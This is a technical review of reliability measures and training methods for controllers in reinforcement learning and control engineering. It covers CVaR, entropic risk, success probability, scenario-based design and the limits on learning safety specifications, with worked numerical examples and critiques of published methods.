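Entropic risk uses every run but gives bad ones exponentially more weight. For small β it is close to E[G] − (β/2) Var(G), and for large β it approaches the worst case. It takes into account all statistical moments of the distribution, not only the mean and variance (*Beyond Expectation* (2026)). A scores 180.5 with β = 0.001, 159 with β = 0.01 and 43 with β = 0.1, and it ties with B at about β = 0.004. Petrik objects that β is hard to interpret and that its effect depends on the units of reward. For example, A beats B by 180.5 to 175 with β = 0.001,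 but if every reward is multiplied by 10 and β stays the same, B wins by 1,750 to 1,591.

Majumdar and Pavone propose judging such measures by imagining an agency that demands a deposit to cover a robot's possible losses. One of their axioms is that the deposit for two robots together should not exceed the sum of their separate deposits. A deposit set at a quantile of the loss can violate this axiom. Suppose each of two robots independently causes a loss of 180 with probability 10%, and the agency demands enough to cover the loss in at least 85% of cases. Each robot alone needs no deposit, but the pair needs 180, because the chance that at least one fails is 19%. If the deposit is instead the average loss in the worst 15% of cases, which is CVaR applied to losses, each robot needs 120 and the pair needs 192, less than the sum of 240.

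### Success probability is an expected reward

The contrast between expected reward and success probability is less fundamental than their names suggest. Suppose that a run earns 1 at its end if it succeeded and 0 if it did not, with no other rewards and no discounting. If the success probability is p, then

expected reward = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Any algorithm that maximises expected reward can therefore, in principle, maximise success probability.

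Xu and Mannor use this identity to turn the search for the highest P(G ≥ c) into an ordinary Markov decision process. They add the reward collected so far to the state, and give a reward of 1 at the end if the total is at least c. In their example, the first step earns +1 or −1 with equal probability. The controller then chooses between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble that earns +1 or −2 with equal probability, and it succeeds if the total is at least 0. Always playing safe and always gambling each succeed half the time. A controller that plays safe after +1 and gambles after −1 succeeds 75% of the time, but it needs the result of the first step as an input. A controller that maximizes expected reward can ignore that result, because the gamble loses half a point on average in either case.

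The identity does not hold when rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.99, a success counts as 0.61 at step 50 but only 0.13 at step 200. If the task ends when the machine reaches its goal, a controller that reaches it at step 50 in 30% of runs, and never in the others, has a higher expected discounted reward than one that always reaches it at step 200. Farhi's equation for the threshold probability also contains a discount factor, so its solution is an exact probability only if that factor is 1.

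Expected reward can also be converted into a success probability. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, scales returns to between 0 and 1 and labels each run a success with probability equal to its scaled return. A's runs at 200 then always count as successes and those at 20 count one time in ten, so A's success probability is 0.91 and B's is 0.875, which are their expected rewards divided by 200. Ordinary training therefore differs from training for reliability in which reward the designer chooses, how they treat the return, and which systems they average over.

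**A shaped reward or the requirement itself.** A shaped reward gives partial credit along the way, which makes learning easier. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, derive one from a formal specification of the task. Apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state, the return equals a score U, which can be positive only if the run meets the specification. If U_max is the highest possible score, it follows that

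success probability ≥ E[U] / U_max.

When the dynamics are deterministic, the set of actions is finite and a run with a positive score is possible from almost every starting state, the controller with the highest expected return provably succeeds with probability 1. When the dynamics are random, the controller with the highest expected return can be less reliable than another. Suppose one controller scores 10 in 90% of runs and narrowly fails in the rest, with a score near 0, while another always succeeds with a score of 5. The unreliable controller has the higher average, about 9 against 5. If 10 is the maximum score, dividing each average by 10 gives a lower bound on the probability of success, which is about 0.9 for the unreliable controller but only 0.5 for the one that always succeeds.

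Expected reward averages the return G itself, so 10 extra points count the same in a run that scores 20 as in one that scores 190. Several reliability measures instead average a non-linear function of G. Entropic risk uses an exponential, which gives extra points more weight in low-scoring runs. For a fixed b, the formula for CVaR counts only points below b. Threshold probability uses a step function, so, as Ramasubramanian and colleagues note, a run gains nothing from improving once it has passed the threshold.

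A badly placed threshold can favour erratic controllers. With the threshold at 180, a controller that returns 200 in 1% of runs and 0 in the rest would rank above B. Russo shows a similar effect in a simulated choice among 100 options. Ninety-nine have an average payoff of 0.5, with outcomes mostly near 0 or 1, and the last reliably yields about 0.9. The learning rule imitates choices that led to a payoff above a threshold. Moderately high thresholds improved the average payoff, because the reliable option usually passed them and the others often did not. With still higher thresholds, the rule selected the volatile options, and the average payoff fell below its starting value.

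A measure can cover one nominal system or a distribution of systems. If the nominal system is one of the 90% on which A works, A returns 200 there and B returns 175. With the threshold at 170, both have a success probability of 1 on that system, so a designer who maximised success probability there would have no reason to prefer B. B's advantage appears only when the measure includes other systems. The choice between one system and many is independent of the other choices, since a designer can also average an ordinary shaped reward over many systems.

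### What an average over systems hides

A controller with a reliability of 90% may succeed in 90% of runs on every system, or it may always succeed on nine systems out of ten and always fail on the tenth. Retrying after a failure has a 90% chance of success in the first case and no chance in the second. The chance that the controller succeeds ten times in a row on a randomly chosen system is 35% in the first case and 90% in the second.

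Controller A is an example of the second situation. Let A* be a controller that, on every system, returns 200 in 90% of runs and 20 in the rest. Over all runs, A and A* have the same distribution of returns, so they score the same on every measure in the table. To tell them apart, a designer can first compute the expected return on each system and then apply a risk measure to those averages. A* averages 182 on every system, so the 10% CVaR of its averages is 182, compared with 20 for A.

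Petrik calls the randomness within runs aleatory uncertainty and the uncertainty about the system epistemic uncertainty, and describes this two-stage calculation as soft-robust. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likewise applies risk measures to uncertainty about the system. (CVaR also has an interpretation as a worst case over altered probabilities, which connects it to robust design.)

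The distinction matters most when machines share the same unknown property, a case that Xu and Mannor mention. Suppose a manufacturer installs controller A in 1,000 machines. If their dynamics parameters vary independently, about 100 will fail. If they all have the same motor from the same supplier, and its strength is the unknown parameter, there is a 90% chance that none fails and a 10% chance that all do. The expected number of failures is 100 in both cases. Repeated tests on a single machine measure success only for that machine's parameters.

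### High average returns and persistent failures

Average returns can also hide starting states from which a controller never recovers. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, looked for such states in two standard simulated tasks. In one, a weak motor has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The penalty at each step is mainly the square of the pendulum's angle from upright, so the best possible return is 0.

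They compared a large neural network, a ten-neuron network and several controllers that each consist of a short formula. They then changed the numerical scheme, the rule the simulator uses to advance the state from one step to the next, but kept the step length the same. The table gives average returns over 100 runs of 200 steps.

| Pendulum controller | Scheme used in training | Changed scheme |
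|---|---|---|
| Large neural network | −149 | −138 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 |
| Ten-neuron network | −157 | −304 |
| New formula, tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 |
| New formula, tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 |

On the original simulator, the published formula and the large network perform almost equally well. On the changed one, the formula's average cost is about five times as high. Cyranka and colleagues traced the losses to persistent solutions, which are runs that never come close to the upright position. Some are periodic, so the pendulum repeats the same motion forever. They used interval arithmetic to prove that these periodic orbits exist. This method carries upper and lower bounds through every calculation, so rounding errors cannot create a false result. The formula tuned by gradient has such an orbit even on the simulator it was trained on.

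Also on the training simulator, an automated search for the worst starting states found a 1,000-step run in which one of the new formulas had a return of −9,870. This equals the return from hanging straight down for the whole run. The worst run found for the large network on the same simulator had a return of −426.

On the other task, in which a cart has to swing its pole up from below, even a large network could have very bad runs. Its average return was about 383 with the training scheme and 381 with the changed one. Cyranka and colleagues searched for bad runs using a score that also penalised speed, and they let runs continue after the cart had left its track. With the changed scheme, the worst score they found was 307 at the usual step length and about −396,000 at half that length.

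Some results suggest that robustness increases with the number of parameters in a controller, but the evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of controllers on two small tasks. The small controllers were also simplified copies of the large network, later tuned for average return, so size was not the only difference. The tests also changed a numerical scheme, which is different from changing a mass or a motor.

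The worst-case return would reveal persistent solutions if the search found them. CVaR, which averages the worst fraction of returns, would reveal them only if they made up enough of that fraction to lower the average.

### A lower confidence bound of the return

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, recommend a measure that keeps the mean and subtracts a penalty for inconsistency:

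lower confidence bound = mean return − k × spread of returns.

The user chooses the parameter k, and k = 0 gives expected reward. For example, one robot might cook an excellent breakfast on 85% of days and burn the eggs on the rest, while another cooks a decent breakfast every day. Both have the same mean reward, but most people would prefer the consistent robot.

They tested this measure on two simulated walking robots, with 256 runs per controller and the same kinds of noise as in training. With noisy motor commands on the four-legged robot, a common algorithm called SAC reached a mean return of 6,752 with a spread of 119. Evolution strategies, which try random changes to the network's weights and move towards those that score well, reached 4,349 with a spread of 0.87. The experiment shows a trade-off between mean return and consistency, and evolution strategies have the higher bound only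 if k is above about 20.

Flageat and colleagues measure spread by the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the returns from their median. They chose it because a few unusual runs have little effect on it, but this is a serious weakness when those runs are the failures. A returns exactly 200 in 90% of its runs, so its median is 200, its spread is 0, and its bound is 182 for every k. With the standard deviation, which they also report, A's spread is 54, and B has the higher bound once k exceeds 0.13.

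But unusually good runs also increase the standard deviation and so count as inconsistency. With k = 4, A's bound is −34. If A's good runs returned 1,000 instead of 200 and its bad runs stayed the same, the bound would fall to −274. This violates another of Majumdar and Pavone's axioms, that a controller which does at least as well as another in every outcome must never count as riskier. CVaR satisfies that axiom, and A's 10% CVaR would stay at 20.

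## How can a controller be trained to maximise its probability of success?

Reliability-based design is an engineering method that treats the uncertain properties of a product as random variables and looks for the design least likely to violate its requirements. Crespo and Kenny apply it to controllers in *A First and Second Order Moment Approach to Probabilistic Control Synthesis*. The designer writes the requirements as inequalities, such as an upper limit on motor force, and searches for the controller most likely to satisfy them when the dynamics parameters φ are random. Crespo and Kenny point out that accepting a small probability of instability may greatly improve performance on the more common systems, although they don't recommend this.

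### The probability of instability

For linear systems, a computer can estimate failure probabilities quickly. In the 1989 conference paper *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems*, Stengel and Ryan score a controller by its probability of instability, an approach they call stochastic robustness. Their program draws random values of φ, computes the eigenvalues of the feedback loop for each draw, and counts the draws in which any eigenvalue has a positive real part, which makes the loop unstable.

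One of Stengel and Ryan's examples is Doyle's system, with the motor's gain factor m as the random parameter. The loop is stable for m between 0.924 and 1.0625 with the lowest possible gains (f = d = 4), but only between about 0.990 and 1.0001 with f = d = 100. Stengel and Ryan drew m from a normal distribution with a mean slightly below 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.094. The probability of instability was 0.48 for the low-gain controller and 0.96 for the high-gain one.

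These figures depend heavily on the distribution. When Stengel and Ryan reduced the standard deviation for the high-gain controller to about 0.005, in proportion to its narrower limits, its probability of instability fell to 0.33. For the low-gain controller, replacing the normal distribution with a uniform one between 0.875 and 1.0625 reduced the probability from 0.48 to 0.27, because a uniform distribution has no tails.

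They also applied loop transfer recovery to the low-gain controller. Once the parameter for the fictitious noise exceeded 100, none of 3,500 random draws was unstable. The parameter had to exceed 10,000 to restore the full margins of an LQR. A designer who needs reliability only under a stated distribution can therefore change the controller much less than one who needs the full margins.

### Searching for a low failure probability

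Marrison, in *Synthesis of Robust Controllers*, used such probabilities to design controllers as well as to score them. The task was a benchmark from 1990 with two masses joined by a spring, in which the controller pushes one mass and measures the position of the other. The masses ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and the spring's stiffness from 0.5 to 2, with uniform distributions. After a disturbance, the system had to remain stable, settle within 15 seconds and never need a push of more than one unit. Marrison minimised the cost

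J = aP_i² + bP_u² + cP_t²,

where P_i, P_u and P_t are the probabilities of instability, excessive control and late settling, and the weights a, b and c express the designer's priorities.

This function is hard to minimise because random sampling makes every evaluation noisy, and because the function is flat wherever a probability is 0 or 1, so small changes to the controller there do not show which direction is better. Marrison therefore varied one design parameter of an LQG controller at a time, tested each of several values on a few random systems, and changed the parameter only if the improvement was statistically significant.

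The controller designed for a general blend of the three requirements had a cost of 0.02. Nine of ten controllers that other engineers had designed for the benchmark scored between 0.05 and 0.12 on the same cost. The tenth also scored 0.02, but it exceeded the control limit on practically every system.

The search missed better solutions. Marrison designed another controller mainly for fast settling, and it had a cost of 0.22 by its own weights. The blended controller had a lower cost of 0.18 by those weights, although Marrison had not designed it for them. Even 0.18 is not a good result. The cost squares the probabilities, so about 42% of the random systems settled too late.

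### Scenario design

If the controller is already fixed, a designer can calculate how many random systems to test it on. A controller that fails on more than a fraction ε of systems passes N independent tests in a row with a probability below (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.01, this bound falls below one in ten billion at N = 2,292. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) states the bound in a general form. It doesn't depend on the number of dynamics parameters, whereas a grid with ten values for each of ten parameters already requires 10 billion tests.

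The calculation no longer holds if the designer uses the same random systems to choose the controller, because the chosen controller will suit those systems better than new ones. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, derived a sample size for this case. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a sharper version, which works as follows:

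1. Draw N values of φ from the distribution D. These are the scenarios.
2. Find the controller for which the highest cost over these N systems is as low as possible. Call that cost h.
3. If N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), then with probability at least 1 − β the controller's cost exceeds h on at most a fraction ε of all systems under D.

Here d is the number of quantities to optimise, including h, and β is the chance that the draws were too unrepresentative for the guarantee to hold. Because β appears inside a logarithm, making it extremely small requires few extra scenarios.

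In their example, the controller has two gains and has to cancel a measurable random disturbance. With ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻¹⁰ and d = 3, the formula requires 5,206 scenarios. The resulting controller keeps the variance of the output below 1.16 on at least 99% of systems. The best controller for the nominal system reduces the variance there to zero, but the variance exceeds 1.16 on some of the other systems. The scenario controller's robustness comes with a higher variance on the nominal system, about 0.12. Alamo and colleagues later reduced the constant 2 in the formula to about 1.59, so the same guarantee needs only about 3,960 scenarios.

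The theorem requires the cost to be a convex function of the controller's parameters, so that a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Neural networks don't meet this condition, and even if they did, a network with 10,000 weights would need about 2 million scenarios for the same ε and β. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) describes the theory for non-convex problems as less developed. Convexity isn't necessary if the designer picks from a finite list of controllers, and the number of scenarios needed then grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. By the bound of Alamo and colleagues, about 5,830 scenarios are enough for a list of a million controllers.

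Another solution is to train the controller on one set of systems and verify it on a fresh one. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) does this for Markov decision processes with random parameters, and its guarantee holds however the controller was trained. The method has only recorded runs of each test system, so it first computes a lower bound on the controller's performance on each one and then applies scenario theory to the bounds. The user can discard the k worst systems, which raises the guaranteed performance but also the stated risk of falling below it.

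When a controller fails verification, the procedure in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) adds the failed cases to the training set, retrains the network and restarts verification from scratch. The guarantee covers only the controller that passes.

Repeated attempts give a bad controller more chances to pass by luck, so Alamo and colleagues lengthen the test each time. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the first test uses 2,353 systems and the hundredth uses 3,274. They also warn against requiring a controller to succeed on every system tested. In one of their examples, the designer accepts failure on 10% of systems, and the best possible controller fails on 7.4%. That controller would pass a first test of 98 systems without a failure only about one time in 1,900. Their test therefore allows some failures, and allows more at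 later attempts.

### Proximal reliability optimisation

Patwardhan and Wang combined reliability-based design with reinforcement learning. Their method, proximal reliability optimisation, has five steps:

1. **Sampling.** Latin hypercube sampling divides the range of each state variable, action and dynamics parameter into N equally probable intervals and uses every interval exactly once. The simulator then runs for a single step from each of the N resulting points.
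2. **A learned model.** A network with two hidden layers of 32 units learns from these steps to predict the next state from s, a and φ. It replaces the simulator for the rest of training.
3. **Per-step reliability.** At each step of a training run, the program draws between a thousand and a million values of φ and predicts the next state and reward for each. The reliability of the step is the share of rewards that reach a threshold, rel_t = Pr(r_t ≥ r_threshold).
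4. **The next state.** The program estimates which of the predicted next states is the most probable, and the run continues from there.
5. **The update.** The program adjusts the controller to increase the expected sum of rel_t over the run.

The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common learning algorithm. A second network, the critic, estimates the total that the controller usually achieves from each state. The advantage A of an action is how much more than this the action leads to. If κ is the action's probability under the new controller divided by its probability under the old one, PPO maximises the average of

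min( κA, clip(κ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A ),

where "clip" keeps κ between 1 − c and 1 + c. Good actions thus become more likely and bad ones less likely, but the controller gains nothing from moving a probability further than the fraction c in one update. The only change from ordinary PPO is that rel_t takes the place of the reward.

Patwardhan and Wang tested the method on the cart-pole and on a pendulum that a motor has to hold upright. The masses and lengths had standard deviations of a third of their means. Gravity varied by 0.03 m/s² and the cart-pole's 10-newton push by 0.1 newtons, and the sensors were slightly noisy. For the cart-pole, they also tested combinations of cart mass and pole mass, and of pole length and gravity, up to three standard deviations from the mean. They report that the controller reached the required reward of 195 throughout this range. On 1,000 random pendulums, it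 stabilised most of them within 100 steps.

### Does the sum of per-step reliabilities measure success?

On the cart-pole, the new objective is the old one under another name. Because each reward is either 1 or 0, any threshold above 0 and up to 1 gives

Pr(r_t ≥ r_threshold) = Pr(r_t = 1) = E[r_t].

The sum of the per-step reliabilities is therefore the expected reward under random dynamics. Ordinary training with domain randomisation maximises the same quantity, so any advantage of the method would have to come from how it generates its runs.

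On other tasks the objective differs from both expected reward and the probability of a good run. Suppose that each of 200 steps has a reliability of 0.99, so that the objective, their sum, is 198. The probability that all 200 steps succeed is then about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰) if the steps fail independently, 99% if the same 1% of systems fail at every step, and 0 if every system fails at exactly two steps. The probability of any failure can't exceed the sum of the per-step failure probabilities, so the objective guarantees some chance of a fully successful run only when it exceeds 199. At 199.9, it guarantees a chance of at least 90%. Crespo and Kenny use a similar measure, the probability of violating a limit averaged over time, which has the same weakness.

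Looking only one step ahead also reveals little about the effect of pole length. In the 0.02 seconds of one step, a push turns an upright 1-metre pole by about 0.17° and a pole a third as long by about 0.5°. Unless the pole is already about to pass the 12° limit, its length therefore hardly affects whether it stays within that limit at the next step. The damage from an unfamiliar length builds up over many steps, because each correction is slightly too strong or too weak.

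This damage doesn't build up in training because every run continues from the most probable next state, so the program discards the unusual systems after one step and draws new ones. No training run follows a single long pole from start to finish, although the controller would have to balance one in use. To measure reliability as defined earlier, the program would have to draw φ once, keep it for the whole run and check at the end whether the run succeeded.

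The tests don't show whether the method works despite these problems. Patwardhan and Wang didn't compare their controller with one trained for expected reward, so the robustness they report might also appear without their method. The map of results they cite for the cart-pole is labelled as being for the pendulum, where rewards are never positive, so a score of 195 is impossible.

The claim of success throughout the tested range is also implausible. Three standard deviations below the mean, the pole would be 1 millimetre long. A single push would give it an angular velocity of about 290 radians per second, and it would pass 12° during the next step whatever the controller did. Patwardhan and Wang say they prove the stability of their controllers, both in this paper and in its conference version, *Reliability-based reinforcement learning under uncertainty* (2020), but their evidence is test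 runs, which cannot prove stability.

### R2L: adding the remaining target to the state

Farhi's method, R2L ("reliable reinforcement learning"), maximises the probability that the return of a whole run reaches a target. It works like Xu and Mannor's construction, except that the state includes the return still needed, ρ, instead of the reward collected so far. After the controller receives a reward of r, ρ becomes ρ − r. The original rewards only update ρ, and the controller is trained on a single reward of 1 per run, given only if ρ reaches zero.

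Let q(s, a, ρ) be the highest achievable probability of collecting at least ρ from now on, if the controller takes action a in state s. For rewards that are never negative and without discounting, the total reaches ρ exactly when the rewards after the present step reach ρ − r. Averaging over the possible next states and rewards gives

q(s, a, ρ) = Σ P(s′, r | s, a) · max over a′ of q(s′, a′, ρ − r),

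with q = 1 once ρ ≤ 0, and q = 0 if the run ends before that. This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the values of the actions available next. Algorithms such as Q-learning solve it by repeatedly moving their estimate of the left side towards a sampled value of the right side.

If later rewards are discounted by a factor γ, the rewards after the present step have to reach (ρ − r)/γ rather than ρ − r. Farhi's version of the equation keeps ρ − r and multiplies the right side by γ instead.

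In the experiments, a run succeeds if a driver crosses a road network within a time budget. The state is the driver's location and the time left. On a 5 × 5 grid of junctions, each link had an average travel time between 1 and 5 and a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5. For a trip from one corner to the opposite one, the learned probability of arriving on time was below 0.5 for budgets up to 20 and close to 1 for budgets of about 23 or more.

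The best direction also depended on the time left. At the central junction, the controller turned one way with less than about 17 units left and another way with more. Farhi interprets this as a switch to a longer but more reliable route. However, even from a junction further away, the probability of arriving on time was close to 1 with 18 units left. The two directions may therefore have been almost equally reliable around the 17-unit threshold.

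For larger grids, Farhi used a deep version of Q-learning, which replaces the table of values with a neural network. Training took 44 minutes and 28.8 million steps on a 10 × 10 grid, and 16.5 hours and 800.5 million steps on a 60 × 60 grid. Farhi does not report probabilities of arriving on time for these grids. The experiments used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which has a greater effect on large grids. The shortest route across the 5 × 5 grid has 8 links, so guaranteed arrival would have a value of 0.99⁸, or 0.92. The shortest route across the 60 × 60 grid has 118 links, so the value would be only 0.31. Discounting also favours routes with fewer links, regardless of their reliability.

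None of these experiments changed the distributions of travel times after training, so they don't test the controller against a dynamics shift. Farhi also didn't compare the learned routes with those that minimise average travel time. The difference might have been small, because the total time over eight links had a standard deviation of at most about 1.4. With so little variation, the route that is fastest on average will often be the most reliable too.

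### Why rare, late rewards are hard to learn from

A reward that comes only at the end of successful runs is called sparse. In principle it is the right reward for maximising the probability of success, but a learning algorithm may never receive it. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row between two actions. An untrained controller choosing at random succeeds about once in a million runs, so a batch of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing no successes. Every run then has the same return, which gives PPO no information about which actions are better.

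When a run does succeed, the single reward at the end doesn't show which actions were responsible. Random dynamics make this harder, because a run may fail due to a poor controller or because no controller could have handled that system. Learning also slows down again once the success rate is high. If a controller succeeds in 99.9% of runs, a batch of 1,000 contains about one failure, and a change from one failure to two is mostly due to chance. These are the flat regions and the noise that Marrison encountered.

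One remedy is a shaped reward. The per-step reliabilities of Patwardhan and Wang also help, because they give the controller feedback long before the end of the run. But per-step feedback can itself be sparse. In their pendulum task, the reward threshold of −0.01 requires the pendulum to be within about 6° of upright and nearly still. Until it gets there, the reliability is 0 for practically every φ, even if the pendulum is swinging in the right direction.

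Crespo and Kenny replace the failure probability with an upper bound that changes smoothly. If a quantity x has to stay below a limit L and its mean is below L, then

Pr(x > L) ≤ Var(x) / (L − E[x])².

For example, a controller with a mean settling time of 10 seconds, a standard deviation of 2 seconds and a limit of 15 seconds has a bound of 0.16. The bound falls whenever the designer reduces the mean or the variance, even if none of the sampled systems fails. It can also be far higher than the actual probability of failure, which is about 0.006 in this example if the settling times follow a normal distribution. When the mean violates the limit, Crespo and Kenny set the bound to infinity, so a designer who starts with a poor controller can't use it as a guide.

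Another approach is to keep the sparse reward and make early successes more common. Marrison first found a robust LQR, then added the filter and tuned the whole controller. Farhi's Q-learning algorithm starts every run with a new location and time budget. Runs that begin next to the destination with plenty of time often succeed even with random moves, and the Bellman equation then passes their values back to locations further away. Learning to reach low targets helps with high ones in the same way, because the value at a need of ρ depends on values at smaller needs.

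Runs can start anywhere in a simulator, but this is often impossible on a real machine. Even when runs can start anywhere, learning can be slow. On the 5 × 5 grid, which has only 25 junctions, the learned probabilities stabilised only after about 40 to 60 million training runs.

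## Does maximising the probability of success protect against changed dynamics?

Maximising the probability of success does not by itself protect against changed dynamics, because the controller with the highest success probability on the nominal system can have a very low one after a small change in the dynamics. If the requirement has no time limit, a tiny change can reduce the probability from 1 to 0.

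### A small risk at every step

The machine in the earlier example earns a reward of 1 per step until it breaks, which happens with probability δ at each step.

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.00001 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of surviving for ever | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of surviving 200 steps | 1 | 0.998 | 0.82 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 99.9 | 91 |

For any δ above 0, the machine is certain to break eventually, after 1/δ steps on average. The probability of surviving forever therefore jumps at δ = 0, while the other two measures change gradually.

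In this example, the discounted return is proportional to a success probability. Suppose the mission ends with probability 0.01 after each step, so it lasts 100 steps on average. At δ = 0.001, the machine outlasts the mission with probability 0.91, which is its discounted return divided by 100. Discounting thus works like a random time limit. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, built a specification language on this idea, in which "always" means "until a randomly drawn deadline".

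The jump matters when a designer has to choose between controllers. Suppose a robot on a slope can either hold its position or step down to a flat ledge. On the nominal system, holding never fails. Stepping down ends in a fall 1% of the time, but a robot that reaches the ledge is safe for good. A designer who maximises the probability of never falling will choose holding, which succeeds with probability 1 rather than 0.99. If the real robot's feet slip with probability 0.001 per time step, holding succeeds with probability 0, while stepping down still succeeds with probability 0.99.

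Maximising the discounted return on the nominal system would also have led the designer to choose holding, which earns 100 there, against 99 for stepping down. On the slippery slope, holding earns 91 and stepping down earns 99. Neither objective protects against the wrong choice, but the mistake looks less bad when measured by discounted return.

### Robust specifications

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) expressed this contrast as theorems in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. A specification is what the controller should achieve, such as a high reward or a condition on the run. Two systems are δ-close if they have the same states, actions and starting state, and no transition probability differs by more than δ. A specification is robust if, for every system and every tolerated loss η > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that any controller that is optimal on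 a δ-close system comes within η of the best possible value on the original system.

Robustness as defined earlier compares one controller's performance before and after a change. Alur and colleagues instead compare the controller with the best controller for the real system.

Discounted reward is robust in their sense because of the simulation lemma, but safety specifications, which require the system to stay in safe states for ever, are not. The proof adapts an example by Littman and colleagues and amounts to making the robot's jump to the ledge very unlikely to succeed. In the designer's model, a robot that holds on slips with probability δ per step, so it is certain to fall eventually, while a jump succeeds with probability δ. The best controller for this model therefore jumps. On the real system, holding never fails and jumping never succeeds, so however small δ is, the chosen controller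 succeeds with probability 0 where 1 was possible.

### Can a discounted reward stand in for success?

Even if discounted reward is robust and success without a time limit is not, a designer cannot always substitute discounted reward for success. Alur and colleagues prove that, for the task of eventually reaching a goal, no discounted reward always leads to the most reliable controller if the designer has to choose the reward and discount factor before knowing the transition probabilities.

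Their proof compares a shortcut with a detour. Suppose first that the shortcut always reaches the goal and the detour never does. A suitable reward must then make the shortcut's expected return higher by some fixed amount. Now suppose that the shortcut fails very occasionally and the detour has a tiny chance of reaching the goal at each step. The expected returns change only slightly, so the shortcut's is still higher. But the detour now reaches the goal eventually with probability 1, so it is more reliable than the shortcut.

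For example, suppose the short cut succeeds at once in 99% of runs and never in the rest, while the detour succeeds with probability 0.001 at each step. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, the short cut scores 0.98 and the detour 0.09. With γ = 0.999999, the detour scores higher. But if the detour's probability of success per step is only one in a million, its score at the same γ falls to about 0.5 and the short cut scores higher again. The theorem also applies to rewards that depend on the whole history of the run.

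Littman and colleagues show how a reward that works for one system can fail for another. Their robot should reach a goal without touching a bad state. One action always passes through a bad state for a single step and then reaches the goal. The other usually avoids bad states, but with probability p it gets stuck in one for ever. The second action is more reliable for any p below 1. With γ = 0.8 and a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty above 0.16 per step in a bad state makes the robot choose the second action when p = 0.1, but no penalty does when p = 0.3. The total discounted penalty for being stuck is five times that for a single visit, so once p reaches 0.2, raising the penalty no longer favours the second action. The remedy is to record whether the robot has already touched a bad state and to penalise only the first contact.

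Average reward per step over an endless run avoids the problem with the detour. If the controller earns 1 on every step after reaching the goal, its long-run average equals its probability of ever reaching it. But this average jumps just as the success probability does. Alur and colleagues also prove that a designer can't fix this by training on a modified simulator, if each step of the modified simulator uses at most one step of the original. Without knowing the transition probabilities, the designer has to modify two nearly identical systems in the same way. The modified systems are then nearly identical too, so a robust objective would yield one controller that is nearly optimal on both, which the ledge example rules out.

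### Learning and checking from a limited number of trials

A learning algorithm estimates the dynamics from finitely many trials, so its estimated transition probabilities are always slightly wrong. Under a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, with high probability, all but N of the controllers that the algorithm outputs are nearly optimal despite these errors. N may depend on the size of the problem and the desired accuracy, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has such a guarantee for safety specifications.

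The proof uses a robot that can stay where it is or move permanently to another spot. One spot is safe, and at the other the robot fails with probability δ per step. Either spot could be the safe one, and no controller can have more than a 50% chance of lasting for ever in both cases. If an algorithm is guaranteed to produce at most N = 1,000,000 bad controllers and δ is one in 20 million, there is about a 90% chance that the first 2,000,001 steps contain no failure. Without a failure, the records are the same whichever spot is safe. Most of the controllers produced in that time would have to be good for the first case and most for the second, so at least one would have to be good for both, which is impossible.

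In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) identified exactly which requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", allow a PAC guarantee. They are the requirements that can be decided within a fixed number of steps. "The pole stays up for 100 steps" qualifies, but "the pole always stays up", a natural description of the cart-pole task, does not. In their counterexample, the algorithm has to observe a transition of probability p. Finding a good controller with 90% confidence takes at least about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million.

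Checking a finished controller is no easier. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) proves that no number of samples fixed in advance is enough to certify that a given controller reaches its goal with probability 1. A rare transition may be the only way to the goal, and until it occurs, the system looks the same as one where the goal is unreachable. Certification becomes possible if the user knows a lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities.

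### Which objectives are learnable?

Later work found several conditions under which guarantees do exist. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that one exists if the objective is uniformly continuous, meaning that for any desired accuracy there is a number of steps after which the rest of the run can change the score by no more than that amount. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, two runs that agree for 459 steps have returns within 1 point of each other. "Always up" fails the condition, because two runs can agree for a million steps before the pole falls in one of them.

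Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, keep the unlimited horizon but assume that the user knows how long a run takes to settle into its permanent behaviour. The number of samples then grows only polynomially, but can still be very large. In a grid task with 12 states and four actions, their formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state to come within 30 percentage points of the best success probability. The algorithm finished in about 40 minutes, and every controller they observed was optimal, so the formula probably requires far more data than necessary.

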